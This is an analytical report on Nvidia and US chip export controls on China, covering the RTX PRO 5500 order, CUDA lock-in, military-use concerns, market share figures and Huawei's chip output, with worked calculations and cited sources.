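In October 2025, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, Huang said the company needed access to China to help fund its research and development in the United States. Export curbs had already caused Nvidia losses. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company expected a cost of $5.5 billion, according to Value the Markets' *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*. The charge it later booked was smaller, at $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. In its February 2025 annual report, Nvidia had told investors that export controls had harmed its competitive position.

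It is harder to show that the losses reduced research. Nvidia's accounts for the two years on either side of the H20 restriction show the opposite:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Ended January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Ended January 2026 | $215.9 billion | More than $18 billion |

Nvidia's research spending rose by around 40 percent in the year it lost most of its Chinese data-center business. That year it also returned about $41 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, more than twice what it spent on research, so it could presumably have paid for more research. Nvidia could plausibly reply that it would have spent more with Chinese revenue, or that the loss will matter when demand elsewhere cools. But there is no sign in its accounts that a lack of money limited its research.

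Defenders add that blocking a sale to China need not reduce Nvidia's total sales, because when Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it can sell the chip to an American company instead. For this reason, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, argued in 2025 for a law that would put American buyers first. Nvidia replied in September 2025 that its H20 sales had no effect on its ability to supply other products. If that is true, the H20 was additional business and blocking it cost Nvidia money. The reply is less convincing for a card that uses the same kind of die as Nvidia's top gaming card, since each die can go into only one of the two.

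Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, objected to weighing Nvidia's research against national security at all. At the hearing on December 3, 2026, she accused Huang of having raised Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). For someone who accepts the security case, extra research at one company would have to be very valuable to make up for stronger Chinese military AI. Nvidia would reply that this assumes the chips help China's military.

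### Developers and Nvidia's software

Nvidia's most distinctive argument concerns CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Over almost two decades, Nvidia and outside developers have built a large library of code for CUDA, and much AI software works best with it. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to adapt its programs to Huawei's software, test them again and find new causes of slow performance. After doing that work, it has less reason to return to Nvidia's chips.

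Huang told investors in May 2025 that the platform that wins the developers wins AI, and that export controls should not drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals. Losing those developers would have effects well beyond China. If Chinese developers publish free models that run best on Huawei's chips, a company in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to use them has a reason to buy the chips too. In his Senate testimony, Huang also described both American infrastructure abroad and open models, which anyone may download and run, as important to American leadership.

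This argument has persuaded some of the officials who administer the curbs. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips. Nvidia's premise is therefore compatible with export controls, and the dispute is over how good the chips must be to keep developers from leaving.

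The main objection is that Beijing wants developers to stop using American chips whatever Washington does. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, has argued that China's drive to replace those chips began years before the 2022 controls. The Chinese government later restricted Nvidia products that US rules permitted, which fits this account. If Beijing will push its companies toward Huawei as soon as Huawei can supply them, American sales in the meantime give China time and computing power, and may not win much lasting loyalty.

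The RTX PRO 5500 also weakens Nvidia's argument that the curbs drive Chinese developers away from its software. The card runs CUDA, like Nvidia's other cards, so engineers who use it stay on Nvidia's software. A per-chip limit makes Nvidia's products in China weaker but leaves CUDA available, and developers have not left as long as Chinese companies want millions of the weaker cards. The argument is stronger for the largest training jobs, because workstation cards are poorly suited to them and companies have more reason to learn Huawei's system.

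Neither side has shown how permanent a switch would be. Having to rewrite software discourages companies from switching in either direction, but large AI companies sometimes do it anyway. Google, for example, trains its own models on chips it designed, and other American AI companies use several kinds of chip at once. If Chinese companies can learn Huawei's software under pressure, they could probably return to Nvidia's for a large enough gain in performance. Huang's claim about winning developers is plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't show that Nvidia could never regain a market it had lost for five years.

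### The military risk

In July 2025, Huang told CNN that Americans need not worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips. He argued that armed forces avoid depending on a rival's technology because the rival could cut off the supply at any time. Nvidia repeated the point in January 2026 and added that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military.

The idea that the Chinese military avoids American chips makes some sense, since a military needs only a small part of a country's computing power and can get priority access to domestic chips. But purchase records contradict it. Reuters reviewed public tenders in January 2024 and found that a People's Liberation Army unit in Wuxi had sought three of Nvidia's A100 chips and one H100. Universities with military ties had also bought small numbers. All of this came after the United States had restricted both products.

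Nvidia told Reuters in 2025, in response to similar findings, that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new, and that restricted products without its support and software would be a poor basis for military use. The quantities were indeed tiny. Four chips are enough for a research project but not for a national intelligence system. The tenders show willingness, which Huang had denied, but provide little evidence of scale.

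Defenders worry more about indirect use. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, and that China's military later used those models. Moolenaar acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help. On this account, the army doesn't need to own Nvidia chips, because it can download a model that a civilian company has trained on legally purchased ones and released. Huang's point that armed forces avoid foreign suppliers does not answer this, because Washington cannot switch off a model the army has already downloaded.

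Inference chips raise the same concern. In July 2025, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and 19 other former officials and specialists asked Lutnick to reverse the decision to let Nvidia sell the H20. They denied that the H20 was "outdated" and warned that inference chips would support autonomous weapons and surveillance as well as consumer products. On a visit to Beijing that month, Huang had praised the feature that worried them, saying that the H20's memory bandwidth suited the models of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

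By December 2026, the dispute was also about whether Nvidia could be trusted. After 11 hours of questioning, Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but Nvidia's defense was that it had not known (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Lawmakers called this "willful blindness" (Schifrin, PBS, 2026, *'Willful blindness'*), and some accused Huang of lying about the company's China sales (CBS News, 2026, *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang testified that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

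Nvidia sells workstation cards openly to ByteDance, whereas data-center chips are smuggled, but in both cases its claim of low military risk depends on knowing who uses its products and for what. Huang conceded in the Senate testimony that no company can stop smuggling alone. As a remedy, Nvidia proposes Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. According to Nvidia, it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and the company will require it of cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. Checking a chip's location can reveal that it has moved to the wrong country, but not whether it is running a shopping assistant or analyzing satellite images for an army.

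### Three million weak cards against the H200

The reported order allows a test of what the limits achieve. They apply to each chip separately, and the memory limit keeps the RTX PRO 5500 at 1,398 GB/s, against 4,800 GB/s for the H200. One H200 therefore has the memory bandwidth of about 3.4 cards. For the whole order, the calculation is:

3,000,000 × 1,398 GB/s = 4,194,000,000 GB/s

4,194,000,000 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 874,000

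Three million cards that are subject to no individual license would have the combined memory bandwidth of some 874,000 H200s, each of which needs one. Other measures give similar or larger results:

| Measure | One RTX PRO 5500 | One H200 | Number of H200s equal to 3 million cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | About 874,000 |
| TPP | 4,800 at most, if capped to the limit | 15,832 | Up to about 910,000 |
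| Memory size | 84 GB | 141 GB | About 1.8 million |

These totals are for the full order, but partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, according to a Reuters source cited by Stan. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, with the combined bandwidth of roughly 44,000 to 87,000 H200s.

The totals also treat the cards as if their capacity simply added up. How far it does depends on the size of the AI model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB and fits on a single card, with some memory left for users' conversations. Since the card rereads those 70 GB for each piece of an answer, its memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on its speed:

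1,398 ÷ 70 ≈ 20 pieces per second

An H200 would reach about 69 pieces per second. Twenty pieces per second is roughly 15 English words, which is still faster than most people read. The card can also work on several users' answers during each pass through the weights. Three million cards could run three million copies of such a model without exchanging any data, and the combined figure is close to accurate in that case.

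Larger models are harder to run on these cards. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each. Eight cards have 672 GB between them, which leaves almost no working space, so the model needs at least nine, while five H200s would hold it. The work also has to be split among the chips. In one common method, each chip holds a slice of every layer and computes part of the result, and the chips combine their parts, typically twice per layer, before continuing. V3 has 61 layers, so each piece of an answer requires about 122 exchanges, and all the chips wait for each exchange to finish.

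The workstation card exchanges data with other cards more slowly. H200s in the same server can use NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated connection between chips, which carries 900 GB/s in both directions combined. The RTX PRO 5500 uses an ordinary PCIe slot, which carries about 128 GB/s, a seventh as much. Sending 10 GB in one direction takes about 0.02 seconds over NVLink and 0.16 seconds through the slot. Engineers can reduce the traffic by giving each card a few whole layers of the model, so that each card passes its results to the next. With many users, all the cards stay busy and total output can remain high. But each answer must still pass through every card in turn, so a single user waits longer.

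Slow links hurt training most, so three million cards would be a poor substitute for 874,000 H200s in training the largest models. They would substitute much better when running small and medium-sized models to answer chatbot requests, which is close to what the buyers reportedly want.

The weaker cards also cost more to run. Lilly says the RTX PRO 5500 draws 600 watts, so the 3.4 cards needed to match an H200's memory bandwidth draw about 2,060 watts, compared with up to 700 for the H200. At the reported price, those 3.4 cards would cost about $39,000, around the top of the range usually quoted for an H200. They also need more servers, cables and floor space. The limit thus works somewhat like a tax, making each unit of computing power more expensive, but a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for much of the lost performance by buying more cards.

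### Outdated because they are too loose

Neither the memory limit nor the TPP limit caps how many cards China may buy. The 2023 performance density measure addresses part of this problem, but only for data-center chips. Oddly, the January 2026 policy caps total shipments of the H200, a stronger chip than the RTX PRO 5500, which has no such cap. If the RTX PRO 5500 stays within the limits, US law would allow China to receive 3 million of them, subject only to Nvidia's production and Beijing's decisions.

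People who want stricter controls can also call the rules outdated, because BIS wrote the original limits mainly with the training of large models in mind, and companies now use a lot of computing power for inference, which they can spread over many weaker chips. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a limit and it could still do AI, the government would control that chip "the very next day". BIS and the White House did not restrict the H20, one such redesigned chip, until April 2025.

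In August 2025, Moolenaar proposed a per-chip threshold that would move with Chinese technology, so that American companies could sell only chips slightly better than those China mass-produces. He also proposed a separate ceiling that would hold China's total AI computing power to about a tenth of America's. If the Ascend 910C counted as mass-produced, this system could let Nvidia sell a stronger chip than the RTX PRO 5500, but probably far fewer chips than Chinese companies have ordered.

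Nvidia accepted limits on quantities in its November press release, which moved it closer to this than its October comment would suggest. It did not say how many chips China should get, which is the point on which the company and its critics disagree most.

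## Have the curbs handed China's chip market to Chinese makers?

Nvidia's warning that the curbs help its Chinese rivals relies heavily on its claim that its share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero. Huang made that claim to the trading firm Citadel Securities in October 2025 and blamed US policy, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia cards a year later, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese makers had simply taken over that share.

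### What the 95 percent measures

Huang did not define the market in the quoted remarks, but BNN Bloomberg describes the claim as being about AI data-center chips. That category excludes gaming and workstation cards, even those that Chinese companies install in data centers.

It also leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The estimate predates the November rule on remote access, so the real share may be lower. But Nvidia has clearly served some Chinese demand indirectly, through cloud companies abroad.

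The 95 percent figure dates from about 2021. In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. By his figures, Nvidia lost almost half of the market over those four years and the rest in about five months, when Beijing was also acting against Nvidia's products.

Nvidia's accounts support the zero, but only for data-center chips. China made up 13 percent of Nvidia's sales in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to The Standard, or about $17 billion. In the quarter from August to October 2025, when Huang gave the interview, Nvidia still reported about $3 billion from China, roughly 5 percent of its revenue. Only about $50 million of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from the H20, its main data-center chip for China. Huang had estimated that China could be a $50 billion market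 for Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China*. A quarter of that is $12.5 billion:

$50 million ÷ $12.5 billion = 0.4 percent

"Zero" was therefore a fair description of Nvidia's sales of data-center chips in China at the time, but not of its whole business there.

The market research firm IDC arrived at a very different share for the same year. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, cites IDC data showing that companies shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of them, or 55 percent. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million, or 41 percent, and the American company AMD shipped most of the rest. Huawei led the Chinese makers with about 812,000 cards, followed by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head,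 with 265,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Kunlunxin, the chip business of the search company Baidu, and the chip designer Cambricon shipped 116,000 each.

Timing explains part of the gap between 55 percent and zero. IDC counted all of 2025, and the H20 needed no license until April. But H20s can't account for most of the 2.2 million cards. Nvidia booked about $4.6 billion of H20 sales from February to April 2025, or about 380,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each. January's sales would add to that, but probably not enough to make H20s the majority. Many of the other cards were presumably weaker products, or chips that server makers had bought earlier and installed in 2025. IDC also counted every card equally, whatever its price or speed.

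IDC's figure is more useful for judging whether Chinese makers have taken over the market, because a company that fills a data center with workstation cards is not buying Huawei's chips for that work. By this measure, Chinese makers gained ground quickly but did not take over. Their shipments doubled in a year from the roughly 820,000 cards IDC counted in 2024, which were some 30 percent of the total.

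The evidence for 2026 is less complete. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication with its own research arm, forecast that Chinese makers would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers, 136 percent more than in 2025. That growth rate implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, far fewer than IDC's 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES must be counting a narrower group of products. Dividing its forecast by IDC's market total would not give a meaningful market share for Chinese makers.

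Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Its outlook for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption is consistent with Huang's figure of zero, though it doesn't measure actual sales. It also doesn't rule out sales of the RTX PRO 5500, which probably belongs to Nvidia's separate "Edge Computing" business because it is a workstation card. Nvidia could therefore deliver every card in the October order and still have no share of the market as Huang defined it.

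### Washington's part and Beijing's part

From the summer of 2025, Beijing often kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products that US rules allowed.

The US and Chinese governments both impeded sales of the H20 in China, and it would be hard to divide the blame between them. The US required a license for the chip in April 2025, then agreed in August to grant licenses in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. By mid-September, Nvidia had shipped none of the chips to China, according to The Standard. The US government had not yet worked out how to collect its share, and Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

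Beijing's responsibility is clearer for the RTX 6000D, which the press also calls the RTX Pro 6000D. That card was within the US limits. In September 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of the cards.

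Reuters had reported a day earlier that demand for the card was weak. Both reports can be true, since orders for tens of thousands of the cards would be few compared with the 1.5 to 2 million that analysts had forecast. Most of the expected sales had therefore not happened before the regulator's reported order, which ended much of what remained. But the companies may have had more than commercial reasons for their lack of interest. Regulators had already warned them against buying the H20, and a company that expects the government to disapprove of a purchase has a good reason to call the product poor value.

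Beijing went further on May 15, 2026, when it stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that many Chinese AI developers were using, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports*, which cited the Financial Times. That month, President Trump also said that China was blocking H200 purchases that the United States had licensed. Trump had an interest in blaming Beijing, but his remark fits the instruction The Next Web described for China's largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors.

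By November 2026, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, according to Chan. Chan connected the decision to the company's tougher stance on China after Huang resigned as chief executive that month. Nvidia's lack of H200 sales late in the year was therefore partly its own choice.

| Product | Washington | Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | License required from April 2025, available from August | Discouraged purchases | Almost no sales by October 2025 |
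| RTX 6000D | Within the limits | Told large companies to cancel orders, September 2025 | Sales far below forecasts |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Within the limits | Stopped import permits, May 2026 | No new legal imports |
| H200 | Case-by-case licenses from January 2026 | Blocked purchases, according to Trump | Nvidia not shipping by November 2026 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Reported as compliant | Signaled approval, September 2026 | Large orders, no deliveries by October 2026 |

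Nvidia could reply that Washington made these refusals easier for Beijing. According to Axios, the Chinese government had come to believe that domestic processors were at least as good as the weakened ones Nvidia was allowed to sell. Better American chips might have been harder to refuse.

The H200 is the best test of this argument, and the result is evidence against it. Beijing reportedly blocked the chip even though its total processing performance (TPP) is about twice that of Huawei's newest chip, so a better product was not enough to reopen the market.

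A shortage of computing power seems to have done more to change Beijing's mind. In September 2026, China's industry ministry asked companies how many RTX PRO 5500 cards they wanted, a shift The News International linked to demand that suppliers such as Huawei could not meet. It is unclear why Beijing would accept this card after refusing the much stronger H200. One possibility is that a workstation card relieves the shortage of computing power for inference without competing with Huawei for large training clusters.

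Asked about the reported approval in September 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports" were restricting American companies. That is more accurate than Huang's remark to Citadel Securities a year earlier, which blamed US policy alone.

The September statement also said the outdated controls covered gaming products released nearly five years earlier. This fits the RTX 4090, which Nvidia released in October 2022 and later withdrew from China because of the TPP limit. Because the statement came three weeks before the October comment and also used the word "outdated", it is the best available clue to what Nvidia meant, though the company may have meant something else in October.

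### What Chinese makers can supply

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 was the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with different memory. Epoch AI lists its speed as 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 8,000 under the US formula. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference when the model processes the user's question, which takes a lot of arithmetic but puts less demand on memory. The 950DT has faster memory and is better at producing the answer piece by piece.

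| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 4,800 at most, if capped to the limit | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |

On paper, both versions are better than a capped RTX PRO 5500 on every measure shown here. The 950DT may also be better value for inference. At Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000, it provides 0.20 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar, compared with 0.12 GB/s for the RTX PRO 5500 at its reported price.

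Specifications leave out software, where Huawei is weaker. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* supports this, reporting that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of the next model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which still ran most of its inference on Western hardware.

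The food delivery company Meituan, by contrast, claims that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

Alibaba offers another alternative. In September 2026, its chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to Chan. That is the seller's own claim, and it doesn't show how many of the chips Alibaba can make. A few weeks later, Alibaba was among the three companies that ordered the RTX PRO 5500. This suggests it couldn't get enough of its own chips, since it would probably use those first.

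Quantity is the larger problem for Chinese makers. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, close to IDC's count of 812,000 shipped, and would make 1.5 million in 2026. To compare companies whose chips differ in strength, it converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same TPP. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to about 23 million:

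880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The comparison uses rated speeds, and Epoch AI thinks the gap in practice is probably wider because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

Some pessimistic accounts go further than these figures support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. On Epoch AI's estimates, about a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. Nvidia's output will also grow, but it would have to grow enormously in a year for the council's claim to hold.

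Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei. Powerful AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, and Chinese producers have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimated that 430,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 would use foreign HBM from old stockpiles or smuggling in 2025. Huawei gave the 950PR a slower kind of memory, probably because it could not get enough HBM.

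Huawei could not meet demand for its AI chips in China in 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that the company had put off selling them worldwide. Nvidia has warned that the curbs will help Huawei win customers abroad, which may still happen.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used mostly satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of a building's cooling units indicate how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

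The researchers then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" around fan blades, a sign that the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. The researchers worked out which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale.

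The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's leading model of 2025, and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs alone provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The estimated total is 81,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty is large, but even at the top of the range Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

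One site cannot stand for a whole country, and the researchers thought that two other Chinese data centers might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei's total sales give a broader view. By the end of March 2026, it had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs:

907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000 H100-equivalents

This is only about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Horinger itself is growing fairly slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, after Huawei adds a building with Ascend 950 chips.

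### What the October order shows

If Nvidia caps the RTX PRO 5500 at the TPP limit, each card provides up to 0.3 H100-equivalents, and 3 million cards provide up to 910,000. Three customers therefore asked Nvidia for about as much computing power as Huawei would produce in 2026. Even if the customers ordered more than they needed because they expected rationing, Chinese makers were far from meeting demand.

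This shortage weakens Huang's claim that China already has the chips it needs. It also weakens the idea that the curbs have handed the market to Huawei, which cannot supply much of it. But it supports Nvidia's complaint about lost sales. The $35 billion order is about twice Nvidia's revenue from China in the year that ended in January 2025, and the buyers offered that much for a product that was not their first choice.

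The order may also reflect a preference for Nvidia, whose software Chinese engineers already know. A lasting preference would support Nvidia's view that it could win back Chinese customers if both governments let it, but would weaken the warning that the curbs are driving developers away for good.

The companies probably ordered Nvidia's cards more because Chinese chips are scarce than because they prefer Nvidia's. They reportedly wanted the cards mainly for inference. Switching to Chinese chips is easier for inference than for training, because a company can adapt a finished model once and then run it on thousands of identical machines. Huawei's chip also looks stronger, based on its specifications, than the card the companies ordered.

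The order doesn't show whether the curbs have handed the market to Chinese makers, because the buyers did not have a free choice between Nvidia's chips and Chinese ones. A better test would be what they buy once Huawei has chips in stock at a similar price. If they still wait months for a weaker Nvidia card, software is probably the reason.

### Would Chinese chipmaking have grown without the curbs?

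Chinese companies were developing AI chips before the October 2022 export rules. Cambricon started in 2016, Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and Alibaba presented its own AI chip in 2019. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and SemiAnalysis describes a secure domestic supply of computing power as a long-term aim of the government. Chinese chipmakers would have grown somewhat even without the curbs, especially as Chinese companies' demand for AI computing rose.

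The curbs very likely made Chinese makers' sales grow faster. Those makers had only a small part of the market around 2021, if Huang's figure of 95 percent for Nvidia's share is roughly right, and they sold 41 percent of cards by 2025. DIGITIMES names the unreliable supply of American chips as one cause of the shift, along with government policy and data center construction. A Chinese cloud company that could freely buy Nvidia's best products would have had much less reason to put up with Huawei's software.

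The curbs on Nvidia's exports give Chinese chipmakers more customers, but Washington also restricts the machines and memory they need to make advanced chips, which limits how many of those customers they can serve. The controls prevent SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, from buying the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as Huawei, and expects that advantage to last until at least 2030.

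The outcome "without the curbs" therefore depends on which ones Washington had dropped. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, and bought foreign memory openly. Its chips would probably have been better, but would have had to compete with Nvidia's best. If Washington had kept only the controls on equipment and memory, Chinese makers would have faced the same competition with the weaker chips they have now. That would have been hardest for them, and it is closest to what Nvidia wants.

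Even then, Beijing could have protected Chinese makers by telling companies to buy from them, as its treatment of the H200 suggests. After four years of changing rules, buyers that expect their American supply to be cut off again also have a reason to keep Chinese suppliers in business, even when they can buy from Nvidia. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said in November 2026 that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the long run, according to Chan.

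## Did the curbs cause the shortage of RTX PRO 5500 cards?

The RTX PRO 5500 was scarce in 2026 because Chinese companies had ordered far more cards than Nvidia planned to make, according to Reuters' sources. US curbs do not cap how many of these cards Nvidia may produce or ship, although The Next Web's title, in which Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs, could suggest that they caused the shortage. The curbs do help explain why so many buyers wanted this card, which Chinese companies ordered in place of Chinese AI chips that were also scarce.

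### Nvidia's own words

No known wording of Nvidia's October comment connects the curbs with the shortage. The verb "blames" came from The Next Web. *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), a short item on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, mentions a spokesperson who acknowledged growing demand, but it doesn't quote the remark or make clear whose spokesperson it was.

Nvidia came closer to linking the curbs to the shortage two weeks later, when Bloomberg asked about the small number of cards Chinese buyers were likely to receive. A spokesperson largely repeated the company's September statement, which criticized US controls as outdated and also criticized China's import limits. Nvidia declined to comment on shipment figures, according to Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026).

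That reply does not explain the shortage. Chinese import limits reduce the number of cards Chinese companies can buy, which should ease a shortage. Nvidia also first gave the reply before any reports of a shortage. It seems to be the company's standard answer to questions about China, and the October comment was probably another version of it.

### How many cards buyers can expect

Two sources told Reuters that Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million cards. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested, and another said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards worldwide in 2027. Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027.

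Bloomberg and The Information later published their own figures. 정 (2026) retold The Information's report for iNews24 in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*.

| Published | Outlet | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Reuters | More than 6 million | At most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027; 5 to 10 percent of requests filled |
| November 4 | Bloomberg | About 6 million | About 1 percent of orders within four months; 700,000 cards by the end of 2027 |
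| December 2 | The Information | More than 10 million | 6 million cards over one to two years |

Even if Nvidia sent every card it made in 2027 to China, it could fill at most half of the orders that Reuters reported:

3,000,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 50 percent

Partners expected much less than that. If the 5 to 10 percent applied equally to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, they would receive 150,000 to 300,000 of the 3 million cards they ordered, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion at the reported price.

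Bloomberg's 1 percent covers a shorter period than the Reuters source's 5 to 10 percent, so it is not necessarily a further cut. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* quotes Bloomberg as saying "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%". According to Radar Digital, buyers expected that many over the next four months, with thousands of cards by December and tens of thousands in February, when regular deliveries would only just have begun. The Reuters source gave no period for the 5 to 10 percent, but it probably covers most or all of 2027. Bloomberg also reported an internal projection at one of the main buyers that put total deliveries at 700,000 cards by the end of that year, nearly 12 percent of 6 million.

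The projection implies a large increase in monthly deliveries. If about 60,000 cards arrive by the end of February, 640,000 remain for the other ten months of 2027, or 64,000 a month. At that pace, delivering the rest of the 6 million would take almost seven more years. Few buyers would wait that long for a card of this generation, so many of the orders are probably not firm.

Rationing can inflate orders considerably. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10 percent of its request has to ask for a million. Supply-chain researchers call this "shortage gaming", and it makes the reported fill rate overstate the shortage. A Tom's Hardware headline about export-compliant products, published a week before the Reuters report, gives a rough idea of normal demand: *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Orders for 6 million cards of a single model would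 be six times that. But the 700,000 cards projected by the end of 2027 would fall short even of those earlier purchases, so the shortage is probably real even if the orders overstate it.

The supply figures are not fully consistent. Between 5 and 10 percent of 6 million orders is 300,000 to 600,000 cards, only a tenth to a fifth of the 3 million that Nvidia could supposedly make in 2027. It is unclear who would buy the rest, since customers outside China can get stronger workstation cards, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. Perhaps 3 million was a ceiling that Nvidia did not plan to reach, or the warning to partners covered only early deliveries. The Information's figure of 6 million cards matches the Reuters ceiling if production takes two years, but is double that ceiling if it takes one. Either way, Nvidia could fill at most about 60 percent of the 10 million orders The Information reported.

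### TSMC and Rubin

TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, prints them on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across and cuts each wafer into dies. A wafer fits about 70 dies the size of the one in the RTX PRO 5500, so three million cards would need about 43,000 wafers, and somewhat more to replace defective dies. Nvidia has to reserve production capacity at TSMC well in advance and divide it among its products.

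Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin from 2027. Free Press Journal strengthened this to "most", but Stan and 권 both described a large part rather than a majority. TSMC declined to comment.

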